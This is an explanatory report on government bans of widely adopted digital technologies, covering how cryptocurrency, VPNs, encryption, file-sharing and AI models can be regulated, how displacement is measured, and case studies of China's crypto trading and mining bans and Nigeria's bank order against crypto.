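# What happens when governments ban widely adopted digital technologies

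## What a ban on a digital technology can act on

Since the 1990s, governments have banned or restricted several digital technologies that large numbers of people already used. A ban is a legal rule that forbids people to use, supply or service a technology. The best-known cases involve cryptocurrency, virtual private networks (VPNs), strong encryption and file-sharing, and since 2023 some governments have issued similar orders against AI models. Some bans ended most of the activity, while others pushed it outside licensed or supervised firms. Courts or governments later lifted some of the bans. Much of the difference in outcomes comes from how each technology works, because that determines which people and firms an order can reach.

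### How the technologies work

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a digital token. Thousands of computers around the world each keep a copy of the same ledger, called a blockchain, which records who holds how many tokens. Anyone with an internet connection and a secret key can send tokens to anyone else without a bank. Miners, who run specialised computers, compete to add new entries to the ledger and earn new tokens for doing so. No company runs the network, so there is no one a government can order to shut it down.

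Most people buy cryptocurrency through an exchange, a firm that takes payment from a customer's bank account and credits the customer with coins. According to *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026), an exchange records trades between its customers in its own ledger rather than on the blockchain, keeps the keys to the coins, and usually lets customers trade only in their local currency. *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025) reports that centralised exchanges processed nearly $3 trillion of trades in December 2024. An exchange needs a bank, a website and often a licence, and a government can act on any of these. The main alternative is peer-to-peer (P2P) trading, in which the buyer pays an individual seller directly by ordinary bank transfer and the seller sends the coins. To the bank, the payment looks much like any other transfer between individuals.

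A VPN is software that encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, often in another country. The user's internet provider can see the connection to that server but not which sites the user visits, and the sites receive the server's address instead of the user's. People use VPNs to reach blocked sites. Companies also use them to let staff into the office network from home, so a government that blocks all VPNs disrupts its own country's businesses. Commercial VPN firms are easy to identify, and internet providers can block their servers once they know the addresses. But a user with some skill can rent a server abroad and install free VPN software on it, and a private server is much harder to find.

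Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The methods are public mathematics, available in textbooks and free code libraries, and every web browser uses them to protect passwords and payments. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company that runs a messaging app cannot read the messages it carries. A government can order that company to change its design or leave the country, but the methods stay public, and a small group can still use a free program after the big apps have gone.

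File-sharing programs let users copy files from one another's computers instead of from a central store. In the common design, the program fetches small pieces of a film or album from many strangers at once and offers each finished piece to others. Users still need to find out who has which file, often from an index such as a company's server or a website that lists files. People also use file-sharing for lawful material such as free operating systems. Governments never banned the technology itself, but copyright law forbids copying without a licence, whatever the tool. Rights holders used that law against people who copied and the services that enabled them.

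A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore shut out a customer or a whole country, and a government can end the service with an order to one firm. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone who has downloaded it can run and alter it without further contact with the developer, and an order to stop publishing does not affect copies people already have. The largest models need expensive computers, though, which many users rent from a cloud company.

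### Who can receive an order

A government can direct a ban at six groups, which vary widely in size and in how easily officials can find their members.

| Party | How many there are | How visible they are |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | One firm for most apps and hosted AI models; scattered volunteers for much free software | A firm has a name and an address; volunteers may be anonymous or live abroad |
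| Host or app store | Two app stores, Apple's and Google's, for most phones outside China; many web hosts, but a few large cloud companies | High, though often under foreign law |
| Internet provider | A handful in small countries, thousands in some large ones | High; most need a licence or registration |
| Payment firm | From a few dozen banks to several thousand, plus a few card networks | Very high; regulators already supervise them |
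| Hardware maker | Very few for advanced AI chips and Bitcoin-mining machines; many for ordinary computers | Makers are easy to find, machines much less so after sale |
| Individual user | Thousands to millions | Usually low; file-sharers are an exception, because their programs show their internet addresses to one another |

Intermediaries are firms that users depend on and that a government can give orders to, such as app stores, internet providers, banks and exchanges. A chokepoint is a stage of supply controlled by so few parties that ordering them to stop halts most of the activity.

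Even a technology whose core has no owner can depend heavily on intermediaries, as cryptocurrency does. *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (Auer and Claessens, 2018) examined the Bitcoin price around 151 news events about regulation from 2015 to mid-2018. Returns were 3.12% lower in the 24 hours around unfavourable news, and news of general bans or of plans to treat the coins as securities had the largest negative effect. The paper attributes this to most people holding coins through firms and needing a regulated institution to turn money into coins. The price drops show that traders thought national rules would matter, but not that the rules stopped anyone. However, the number of transactions and of active addresses, a rough gauge of users, also moved with the news for most of the coins the paper could check. S&P Global likewise expects decentralisation to be only partial in many cases, leaving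 central gateways that supervisors can watch.

Orders can also reduce the use of software that nobody operates. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum and several other blockchains that pools many users' deposits, which makes it hard for outsiders to match a payment to its source. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it under sanctions, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it, but the programs kept running. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) followed its transactions on three blockchains and found that volume and the diversity of users dropped sharply and stayed down. After the Treasury removed the sanctions in March 2025, activity recovered only in part. The sanctions worked as friction, making the service less attractive but not impossible to use. The drop in traffic doesn't show whether users gave up on hiding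 their payments or found another way to do it.

### Total, partial and de facto bans

A total ban covers users as well as firms. Algeria passed one on cryptocurrency in July 2025. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the law makes it a crime to own, issue, trade, mine or promote cryptocurrency, with up to a year in prison and fines of up to 1,000,000 dinars (about $7,700).

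A partial ban covers only some parties or some functions. Nigeria's central bank, for example, barred commercial banks from handling crypto transactions. In August 2026 Brazil's data protection authority acted against the chat service Discord over the protection of minors. Discord suspended video calls, screen sharing and livestreams there but kept text messages and voice calls, according to the public log of the VPN provider Proton VPN (2026).

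The number of countries that ban cryptocurrency depends on what counts as a ban. *New Report on “Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World” Published* (Law Library of Congress, 2021) separates explicit bans from implicit ones, which include rules that keep banks away from crypto or close exchanges. The Atlantic Council, a think tank whose figures ICIJ cites, looked at 75 countries and found cryptocurrency mostly legal in 45, partially banned in 20 and generally banned in 10. So 10 or 30 of these countries have a ban, depending on whether partial bans count.

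In a de facto ban, a service stops working or firms stop offering it, but no authority publishes a rule or announces a prohibition. According to Proton VPN's log, people across Guinea lost access to Facebook, YouTube and TikTok in July 2026 without any official explanation, and users across Oman had trouble reaching TikTok that August although the government had announced no ban.

Firms under regulatory pressure can produce much the same result. Monero is a coin designed to hide who pays whom. The exchanges OKX Korea and UpBit dropped it in 2019, Bittrex in 2021 and Huobi in 2022. They often gave no explicit reason, but *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* identifies regulation as the likely cause and describes users then moving to P2P and decentralised platforms. Conversely, officials sometimes stop enforcing a ban that is still law. This is not a reversal, which requires a government to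 lift the ban formally or a court to strike it down.

### Measuring what moved

Displacement is activity that moves to another channel or country because of a ban, rather than ending. Suppose that licensed exchanges in a country handle 100 units of trade a month and informal traders handle none. After a ban, licensed trade falls to 5 units and informal trade rises to 40. Licensed firms have lost 95 units, of which 40, or 42%, have moved to informal traders. Total trade has fallen by 55%, from 100 units to 45. A critic of the ban could correctly cite the 42% and a minister the 55%, but counting only licensed firms would overstate the fall in total trade as 95%.

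These results depend on the informal figure, which is also the hardest to obtain. About 63% of the lost trade would have moved to informal channels, and total trade would have fallen by only 35%, if informal trade were actually 60.

Activity can also move abroad. Bitcoin mining is an especially clear example because the network pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. When one country bans mining, miners elsewhere each earn more, which draws in more machines. According to *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024), researchers widely accept that such bans relocate mining after a period of adjustment rather than permanently reducing it. A country's statistics could therefore show that mining there had stopped even though the world total had barely changed.

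A milder form of this followed when the UK began requiring age checks on pornography sites in 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that traffic fell sharply at many sites that introduced checks and rose at some that did not. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks. Ofcom now asks whether search engines, operating systems and app stores should do some of the checking, which would shift part of the duty from many websites to a few large firms.

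Use of a technology can fall after a ban for reasons other than the ban. TRM Labs' *Q1 2026 Global Crypto Adoption Index* (2026) estimates that global retail crypto activity was 11% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the firm attributes this mainly to economic conditions. A country that had banned crypto that winter would probably have seen a drop even without the ban. Researchers have two common ways of separating a ban's effect from such background changes.

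Difference-in-differences compares the change in a country that imposed a ban with the change over the same period in similar countries that did not. If trade fell by 55% in the country with the ban and by 11% in the others, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 44 percentage points, provided that trade would have changed by the same percentage in all of them without the ban.

When no single country makes a good comparison, researchers can use synthetic control. They combine several countries without the ban into a weighted average, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the banning country before the ban. They estimate the ban's effect as the gap that opens between the two afterwards.

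Dufouleur's study measures the gap between the local Bitcoin price and the dollar price, which is useful where nobody can observe the volume of trade. It uses a statistical model related to difference-in-differences to remove fixed differences between countries and shocks that hit all of them in the same week. Partial bans, mostly on banks, were associated with wider gaps, which suggests that they cut local markets off from the rest of the world. Dufouleur dates each rule from the day it took effect, because announced rules often never do, and finds that enforcement mattered in the long run but not in the short run. The price data exclude six currencies with especially large gaps, including the Indian rupee, so the results do not cover India's well-known bank ban.

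### Two traps in the evidence

Banned activity is hard to count because people have reason to hide it and the licensed firms that used to record it no longer handle it. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain data, estimates crypto use by country by adding up the flows into each exchange or similar firm and dividing them among countries according to web traffic. It covers about 600 firms but has traffic data for only about 432, so its country totals leave out the rest. Its country estimates also leave out Iran, because so many Iranians use VPNs that they barely appear in the traffic data. TRM's report is inconsistent about Turkey, whose volume grew by 7% over the year according to the text but fell by 7% according to the table of the top ten countries.

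A similar index from the analytics firm Chainalysis ranked Pakistan eighth in 2023, although the country formally banned crypto trading. Fortune (2023) noted that the index may still have missed part of the Pakistani market, because many deals there were informal and peer-to-peer. When an index misses such deals, a ban looks more effective than it was.

Much of the remaining data comes from firms that sell the banned product, and their figures tend to err the other way. Proton VPN reports sign-ups as a percentage increase over an unstated baseline. It logged a rise of 60,000% in Gabon in February 2026, after the media regulator suspended social media. That would be about 6,000 sign-ups a day if the baseline were ten, or about 600 if it were one.

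In Britain, a VPN seller's figure can be compared with one from the regulator, which is rarely possible. CyberInsider reported that Proton recorded a 1,200% rise in UK sign-ups after online age checks began on 25 July 2025. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026) cites Ofcom figures showing that daily users of all VPN apps temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. Both can be right, since Proton counted a burst of new registrations at one company and Ofcom counted daily use across the market. Proton's figure alone would greatly exaggerate the change in VPN use.

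The regulator Ofcom's own number is also an estimate, based on data from the app analytics firm Apptopia. Ofcom told the news site ISPreview that its provider produces such figures by training models on several data sources. It is also unclear how many of the extra users were children avoiding the checks. BMG Research surveyed 2,299 young people aged 11 to 17, and 26% said they had used a VPN, but BMG warns that people may over-report or under-report what they do.

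Any list of famous bans is likely to contain too many failures, so the share of failures on it is a poor estimate of how often bans fail. Failed bans make news because people evade them in public, companies publish charts and sometimes crowds protest. After Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, for example, Proton VPN recorded an 8,000% jump in sign-ups, and there were mass demonstrations. When a ban works, most people turn to something else, and reporters have little to cover. Proton's log has the same bias because the company lists only events that came with a significant spike, so a block that few people tried to get around would never appear there.

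## China's bans on cryptocurrency trading and mining

When the Chinese government began to restrict cryptocurrency, China had the world's busiest Bitcoin exchanges and most of the miners. Regulators closed the exchanges in 2017, and authorities shut down mines across the country in 2021. People in China still trade and mine, but the scale is hard to measure, so observers disagree about whether the bans succeeded.

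### The rules from 2013 to 2026

China's first rule on Bitcoin came in December 2013, when the central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBOC), joined four other regulators in barring banks and payment firms from dealing in it or providing services for it. According to the Library of Congress, the notice defined Bitcoin as a virtual commodity and warned citizens of the risks, but left them free to trade it online. The exchanges kept operating for almost four more years. *Decoding Cryptocurrency in China*, a mid-2017 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, described buyers who went through a third party such as a broker because banks could not serve them.

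On 4 September 2017 seven regulators declared initial coin offerings (ICOs) illegal. In an ICO, a project raises money by selling new digital tokens to the public. The regulators also barred trading platforms from exchanging yuan for cryptocurrency, buying or selling coins themselves, or setting prices. Authorities could shut down the website of a platform that refused, remove its app from app stores and suspend its business licence. On 15 September officials in Beijing summoned the heads of the city's exchanges and reportedly told them to stop registering customers at once and to name a date for ending all trading. By July 2018, 88 exchanges and 85 ICO platforms had left the market, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2018).

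Some exchanges moved their servers abroad and kept serving Chinese customers. In August 2018 a government task force used the country's internet filtering to block 124 of them, according to Caixin Global's *China's Central Bank Warns of New Crypto Risks* (2018).

The government went much further in 2021. It introduced new restrictions on mining in May and June. In June the People's Bank of China (PBOC) also summoned several large banks and the payment service Alipay and told them to follow the 2013 and 2017 rules strictly, as it describes in *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*. In a notice published on 24 September, the PBOC and nine other authorities, including the Supreme People's Court and the police ministry, declared business related to virtual currencies illegal. The *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* gives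 gambling, fraud, pyramid schemes and money laundering among its reasons. On the same day the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, published a notice that prohibited new mining projects and called for existing ones to close.

The ban covers everyone who supplies or services cryptocurrency, but the trading notice did not make owning coins a crime. The ban deters users mainly by withdrawing legal protection. The notice warned that contracts to invest in coins could be void, so an investor cheated by a dealer has little hope of recovering the money in court.

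The PBOC met with twelve other bodies on 28 November 2025. Its account, *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, credits the 2021 notice with notable results but says speculation has "resurged recently". The authorities kept the prohibition and stated that it covers stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers try to hold them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

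On 6 February 2026, eight authorities replaced the 2021 notice with Notice No. 42. According to *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation*, by the law firm Reed Smith, it prohibits the same activities as before, bars firms and individuals abroad from supplying crypto services in China, and requires existing mining projects to end. But the law firm Fangda Partners says it also allows, for the first time, some tokens that represent real-world assets, although the details remain unclear.

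### What happened to trading

The best-known figure for the effect of the 2017 rules comes from the PBOC, which announced in July 2018 that trading between Bitcoin and yuan had fallen from a peak of more than 90% of the world total to less than 1%. Xinhua quoted a blockchain analyst, Zhang Yifeng, who said that timely action had protected the country from sharp swings in price. The 1% figure is probably accurate, but the 90% figure overstates how much real trading took place at the peak.

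Until January 2017 the big Chinese exchanges charged no trading fees, and Rhodium Group reports that automated programs inflated the exchanges' volumes by buying and selling the same coins thousands of times. On 24 January, while the PBOC was inspecting them, the three largest exchanges introduced a fee of 0.2% on every order. Volume dropped by as much as 90% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bitcoin trading volumes plunge in China after introduction of transaction fees* (2017). At the exchange OkCoin, trading in a single hour fell from 10,062 bitcoins the day before to 1,026. Such a small fee is very unlikely to have driven away nine in ten genuine investors, so the drop supports Rhodium's account of inflated volumes.

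An older estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, reported by PYMNTS, found that Chinese exchanges accounted for 42% of all Bitcoin transactions in June 2016. This measures something different from the PBOC's 90%, since most trades on an exchange never reach the blockchain, but it suggests that China's real share was far below the official peak.

Most of the fall in yuan trading came before the government closed the exchanges in September 2017. Rhodium Group found that the three big exchanges' share of world trading fell from 98% to below 20% within about a month of the PBOC announcing inspections on 11 January. In February the exchanges stopped customers from withdrawing bitcoins. Customers could still sell their coins for yuan but could not move them elsewhere, and in April Bitcoin was on average 14% cheaper in yuan than in dollars. The exchanges lifted the freeze around the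 end of May, but yuan trading recovered to only about 20% of the world total. The September closure therefore removed roughly a fifth of reported world volume. Inspections, fees and the withdrawal freeze had already caused the rest of the fall without any formal ban on trading.

The fees cannot explain all of the earlier fall in Chinese exchanges' share of bitcoin trading. If those exchanges handle 98 of every 100 bitcoins traded, and their volume drops by 90% while trading elsewhere stays the same, they still handle 9.8 of the remaining 11.8, or 83%. For their share to reach 20%, their volume would have to fall to 0.5, a drop of more than 99%. The rest of the fall must have come from the freeze on withdrawals, fear of worse to come, or growth in trading elsewhere.

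There is good evidence that trading elsewhere grew. *Regulating cryptocurrencies* shows a massive shift of Bitcoin trading towards other Asian currencies around the end of January 2017, when China hinted at strict rules. In *Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets*, Borri and Shaknov (2020) studied a Chinese rule change that severely restricted Bitcoin trading by comparing volumes and prices across currencies and types of exchange. Volume fell by an unprecedented amount on the Chinese market but rose strongly in Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars and on Chinese P2P exchanges. Bitcoin's relative price in those markets also rose.

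The price result helps to separate displacement from the worldwide boom of 2017. A general boom would raise volume everywhere but would not by itself make Bitcoin more expensive in one market than in another, whereas a sudden arrival of buyers in particular markets would. Rising local demand could have the same effect, and it was strong in Korea, where Rhodium Group found that Bitcoin traded at an average of 20% above the dollar price in May 2017. The results also do not show how much of the lost Chinese trade reappeared, because volume on a small P2P exchange can rise tenfold and still replace only a small fraction of what a large exchange handled.

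China may be unusual in this respect, since *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Werbach and Feinstein, 2021) studied many countries and found no systematic evidence that regulation drives traders abroad.

### The market that remained

The 2017 rules did not explicitly ban over-the-counter trading, which includes peer-to-peer (P2P) deals. Caixin Global reported in 2018 that some firms had stayed on the mainland to act as market-makers and guarantors for such deals. In a typical deal today, a buyer picks a seller on an offshore platform and pays by bank transfer or payment app, so the yuan moves only between Chinese accounts. The platform holds the seller's coins until the seller confirms receiving the money, then releases them to the buyer. The coin is often Tether, the largest stablecoin, which the buyer can exchange for Bitcoin or other cryptocurrencies on an offshore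 exchange.

The PBOC's 1% figure leaves out purchases in which someone buys Tether with yuan and then Bitcoin with Tether, because the buyer never trades Bitcoin for yuan. The central bank later put China's share of Bitcoin transactions at 10%, according to FX Empire's *PBoC claims China's share in Bitcoin transactions dropped to 10%*. Either trade had grown back since 2018 or the bank was counting something broader. The latter seems more likely because exchanges had not resumed trading in yuan.

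Chainalysis produced the most widely cited independent estimate, that people in mainland China received about $86 billion in cryptocurrency from July 2022 to June 2023. Like TRM Labs, it relies mainly on web traffic to divide the flows among countries, a method with two weaknesses that matter a great deal in China. VPNs hide where users are, which lowers the estimate, and money moved between several services can be counted more than once, which raises it.

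The mainland's $86 billion was small for its population. Chainalysis estimated about $64 billion for Hong Kong in the same year. Hong Kong has about 7.5 million people and the mainland about 1.4 billion, so the flow per person was roughly $8,500 in Hong Kong and $60 on the mainland. Hong Kong is a financial centre with many professional traders, and some of its volume may come from mainland customers. Even if the true mainland figure were five times as high, it would still be about $300 a person.

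People in the remaining market also risk being defrauded. In June 2025 a platform called DGCX allegedly used Tether in an illegal fundraising scheme that defrauded about 2 million investors of 13 billion yuan ($1.9 billion), according to Caixin Global's *China reinforces crypto ban, maps rules for real world asset tokens* (2026). The average loss was about $950, which suggests that many of the victims were ordinary savers. The case shows that the ban had not stopped people from selling crypto schemes to the public, but it does not show that the ban caused the losses, since similar frauds happen in countries where cryptocurrency is legal.

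### The miners

Bitcoin miners compete by guessing. A machine runs a batch of new transactions and a trial number through a formula, and the miner wins the round if the result falls below a target. Otherwise, the machine tries another number. The hash rate is the number of attempts, or hashes, per second. It is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion hashes. A miner with 10% of the world's hash rate can expect to win about 10% of the new coins.

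Anyone can estimate the total hash rate from the blockchain, but the blockchain doesn't show where the machines are. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their work and share out the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge, collected location data from several pools and treated them as a sample of the whole network. Its figures are the main record of the 2021 ban. For recent years the main source is Hashrate Index, which belongs to the mining company Luxor. It uses a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines, and data on which firmware (built-in software) miners install (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Because the two methods differ, a small change between one series and the other means little.

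| Date | China's estimated share of world hash rate | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% (about 145 EH/s) | Hashrate Index |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% (about 120 EH/s) | Hashrate Index |
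| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% (about 115 EH/s) | Hashrate Index |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen by more than a third before the crackdown. Miller, in *The Bitcoin Mining Backlash; Dogecoin's Unhappy Inventor*, reported at the time that the Cambridge data showed miners leaving China before the restrictions of May and June 2021. Comparing the 75% share in 2019 with any later figure therefore credits the ban with a decline that began before it.

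Cambridge's estimate of zero is almost certainly wrong. A fifth of the world's mining capacity could not have vanished and then reappeared within a month, since a large site needs transformers, cooling and thousands of machines. Cambridge's explanation was that many miners had kept working in secret and connected through foreign servers to hide their location. The 22% for September is more plausible, though it too would miss anyone still hiding. If the network had been the same size in April and September, a fall from 46% to 22% would mean that about half of China's capacity had gone. *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining*, a November 2021 report in the state-owned Global Times, cited an unnamed industry insider who put the loss much higher, saying that at least 80% to 90% of capacity had closed or moved abroad.

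Much of the lost capacity went to other countries. The network's total hash rate roughly halved between May and July 2021, then returned to about its previous level by the end of the year. Cambridge's estimate of the American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and its estimate of Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%. These increases exaggerate the early migration, because removing China's 46% from the total raised every other country's share. That alone would have brought the American share to 31%. The later recovery of the total hash rate is better evidence of relocation.

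Kazakhstan then rationed miners' electricity and cracked down on illegal operators, and by mid-2026 it had dropped out of the world's top ten mining countries, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

Miners are much easier to find than traders because they use so much electricity. A typical machine draws about 3 kilowatts day and night, so a site with 10,000 machines needs about 30 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Few other businesses use so much power at such a steady rate, and two state-owned companies own almost all of China's grid. The 2021 rules used this control over electricity against miners. According to China Justice Observer, the NDRC's notice classed mining as an industry to be eliminated, prohibited mines disguised as data centres, and set power-supply measures against existing mines. Some local governments had earlier attracted miners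 with cheap power, tax breaks and land, but they now had a reason to cooperate. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the central government would include the ban on new mines in its assessment of their energy saving. In November 2021 the NDRC said it was also considering punitive tariffs for people who mined on household electricity prices, according to China Daily.

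Miners returned where these controls were weakest. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported that brokers and distributors had been shipping notable batches of machines to mines in Xinjiang, a thinly populated, energy-rich region in the far west that covers about a sixth of the country. A mine there that buys power directly from a generator does not show up on the public grid. The newsletter relied on unnamed people in the supply chain and could not verify the sites. It also could not confirm rumours from anonymous social media accounts that police had raided mines in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines.

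Later figures are consistent with the authorities having acted against these mines. China's estimated hash rate fell by about 21% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, from 145 to 115 EH/s, while the world total fell by about 9%. Philpot attributes China's decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. But Bitcoin's price also halved after October 2025, and miners everywhere switched off their older machines. If hidden mines in China use older machines than American mines, they would have shrunk faster even without raids.

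China remains the third-largest mining country, behind the United States and Russia. In the spring of 2021, before the ban, it had 46% of a network that ran at less than 200 EH/s, so its hash rate was less than 92 EH/s. Its hash rate may be higher now, but mining in China could still be using less power than before, because modern machines compute several times as many hashes per unit of electricity.

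### Success or failure

Whether the bans worked depends partly on which of the government's aims is considered. The NDRC wanted to save energy and cut carbon emissions. It probably achieved part of that within China, since perhaps half of the mining capacity left the country in 2021. The climate benefited much less, because the machines that left kept using electricity elsewhere, including in Kazakhstan, where most electricity comes from coal.

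The bans did better at keeping the general public out of the market. In 2016 anyone in China could open an account with a large domestic exchange and trade without paying fees. A buyer today has to get around the internet filter and send money to a stranger, with little legal protection. The comparison with Hong Kong suggests that these obstacles keep most people away. Between December 2017 and July 2018 the price of Bitcoin fell by about two-thirds, and fewer Chinese households probably lost money than if the exchanges had stayed open. Households that stayed out also missed the later rise to about $126,000 in October 2025, but the regulators wanted stability and would not count missed profits as a failure.

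The informal trade that survives matters more for the goal of stopping illegal transfers of money abroad, because a few wealthy people can move large sums through a small market. The PBOC opened its inspections in 2017 during heavy capital outflows, and in November 2025 it still listed illicit cross-border transfers among the risks of stablecoins. If a tenth of the $86 billion that Chainalysis estimated had been money leaving the country, the outflow would have been about $8.6 billion in a year. That is a lot for the police to trace, but less than 0.1% of China's annual output of about $18 trillion.

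## Cryptocurrency bans in Nigeria, India and Bolivia, and how they ended

China's ban covers exchanges, banks and miners, and it remains in force. Nigeria, India, Bolivia and Pakistan relied mainly on orders to banks. India's Supreme Court ended the order there, and the authorities in the other three countries decided to let firms serve markets that had survived the bans. The Taliban's ban in Afghanistan has largely held, though under very different conditions.

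### Nigeria's order to the banks

On 5 February 2021 the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) told banks and other financial firms to find customers who traded cryptocurrency or ran exchanges and close their accounts immediately. The CBN said it was concerned about investors' losses, money laundering and terrorist financing. *Nigeria's crypto crackdown causes confusion* (Muvunyi, 2021) reported that Nigeria was then the world's second-largest Bitcoin market after the United States, and that the order angered people who saw crypto as a refuge from a battered economy.

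The CBN's order may also have had a political motive. In October 2020 young Nigerians protested against police brutality, and organisers who had trouble with their banks took donations in cryptocurrency. New Lines Magazine reported that this irritated the government. The order came about four months later, but the CBN did not give the protests as a reason for it.

Nigerians could still own and trade coins, but local exchanges could no longer take deposits in naira, so their customers turned to peer-to-peer (P2P) platforms such as Paxful, LocalBitcoins and the P2P service of the exchange Binance. Banks could rarely identify the P2P payments. An executive at the exchange Luno told Adesina (2021) that the order was a considerable shock, and a source quoted by S&P Global said that young people found P2P after an initial shock.

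### How much of the rise came from the ban

The best-known figure for the move to P2P is a 27% rise in Bitcoin trading within about three months of the ban. Namcios took it from the analytics site UsefulTulips for *Bitcoin Peer-To-Peer Trading In Nigeria Rises 27% Since Central Bank's Ban*, an article in Bitcoin Magazine, which promotes the currency, and argued that such bans only strengthen Bitcoin. Quartz reported that trade on Paxful and LocalBitcoins grew from $32 million at the start of 2021 to more than $44 million in August, a rise of about 38% if both are monthly figures. Adesina (2022), in *Nigeria's Bitcoin P2P trading surge by 16% since CBN enforced crypto ban*, put the rise at 16% by the first anniversary of the order.

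Bitcoin's price was also rising worldwide, which increases the dollar value of trade even if the number of coins traded stays the same. The table therefore shows the growth in trade divided by the growth in price, assuming that all three figures are in dollars.

| Period | Growth in Nigerian P2P trade | Approximate growth in Bitcoin's price | Implied change in coins traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May 2021 (Namcios) | 27% | 50% | down 15% |
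| Start of 2021 to August 2021 (Quartz) | 38% | 13% | up 22% |
| February 2021 to February 2022 (Adesina) | 16% | 10% | up 5% |

By this calculation, the 27% growth was smaller than the rise in the price. This probably overcorrects, because someone spending a fixed sum in naira buys fewer coins when the price goes up. But other markets were growing much faster. *Africa's crypto market has grown by $105.6 billion in the last year* (World Economic Forum, 2021) cites Chainalysis's estimate that the value of crypto received in Africa grew by 1,200% in the year to June 2021. The wider boom could therefore account for all of the growth on these platforms.

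The figures may still understate how much trade the order displaced, because Quartz counted only two platforms and Binance was expanding quickly. Binance's P2P users across Africa increased by 2,228% between January and April 2021, according to Adesina, though the baseline isn't stated.

The share of the licensed exchanges' trade that moved to P2P is unknown because the exchanges did not publish their volumes from before the order. Four years later, De Luna Martinez and Kale (2025) found that neither the authorities nor the main exchanges published trading volumes, so their paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Regulating the Crypto Market in Nigeria*, relied on Chainalysis instead.

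Chainalysis estimated that Nigeria's crypto transactions totaled $56.7 billion from July 2022 to June 2023, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria's volume of crypto transactions grows by 9% to $56bn* (2023). The order to banks was in force throughout. The total was about $250 per Nigerian, compared with about $60 per person in mainland China over the same period. Crypto markets were in a slump that year, and IT-Online reported that Nigeria was one of only six countries where volume grew.

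The February 2021 order does not explain the growth of P2P trading well either, because trading should then have jumped soon afterwards. Chainalysis's rankings of P2P exchange volume, which Techpoint Africa reports, put Nigeria 18th in 2021, 17th in 2022 and first in 2023. By then the naira was in crisis. The government let the official exchange rate fall sharply in June 2023, and banks were short of dollars, so dollar stablecoins were an obvious substitute.

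Much of this trade probably came from businesses. De Luna Martinez and Kale report that transfers above $10,000 made up about 76% of trades from July 2023 to June 2024, though this is more likely a share of value, since few Nigerians could afford such sums. Importers and dealers who need dollars have a much stronger reason to get around a ban than someone buying a little Bitcoin hoping for a profit.

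### Nigeria lifts one ban and imposes another

On 22 December 2023 the CBN allowed banks to open accounts for crypto firms licensed by Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It said global trends had shown a need to regulate these firms, and cited the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF's Recommendation 15 requires countries either to license and supervise crypto firms or to ban them and enforce the ban. FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026) is its latest review of how far countries have done so.

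Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission published rules for licensing crypto firms in May 2022, and a money-laundering law passed that year treated the firms as financial institutions, but the central bank's 2021 order still kept them from opening bank accounts. In February 2023 the Financial Action Task Force put Nigeria on its grey list of countries with weak controls. Godwin Emefiele, the central bank governor who had issued the order, lost his post that summer, which made it easier for the bank to change its policy. The bank did not say that the order had failed.

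Banks still may not hold or trade crypto themselves or accept it as security for loans, and Nigerians may not use it to pay for goods and services. The reversal had little immediate effect because no exchange had a licence. The SEC gave provisional approval to the first two exchanges, Quidax and Busha, in August 2024.

By then the government had turned against the informal market. The naira fell from about 900 to the dollar at the start of 2024 to more than 1,500 in late February. Binance's P2P service publicly displayed a live price for the dollar, often well above the official one, and officials accused such platforms of helping speculators. The government had internet providers block several exchanges and detained two Binance executives who had come to Abuja for talks. Binance ended all its naira services in March. One of the executives escaped, and the other, Tigran Gambaryan, stayed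 in custody until October, when prosecutors dropped the charges.

The CBN governor, Olayemi Cardoso, said that $26 billion had passed through Binance in Nigeria in a year from sources and users that the bank could not adequately identify. De Luna Martinez and Kale give the same figure for the unlicensed global platforms as a group. That is 44% of the $59 billion that Chainalysis estimated for all Nigerian crypto transactions from July 2023 to June 2024. The two periods do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the 2021 order helped move much of the market onto foreign platforms that no Nigerian regulator supervised. There were so few of these platforms that restricting them could also restrict the market.

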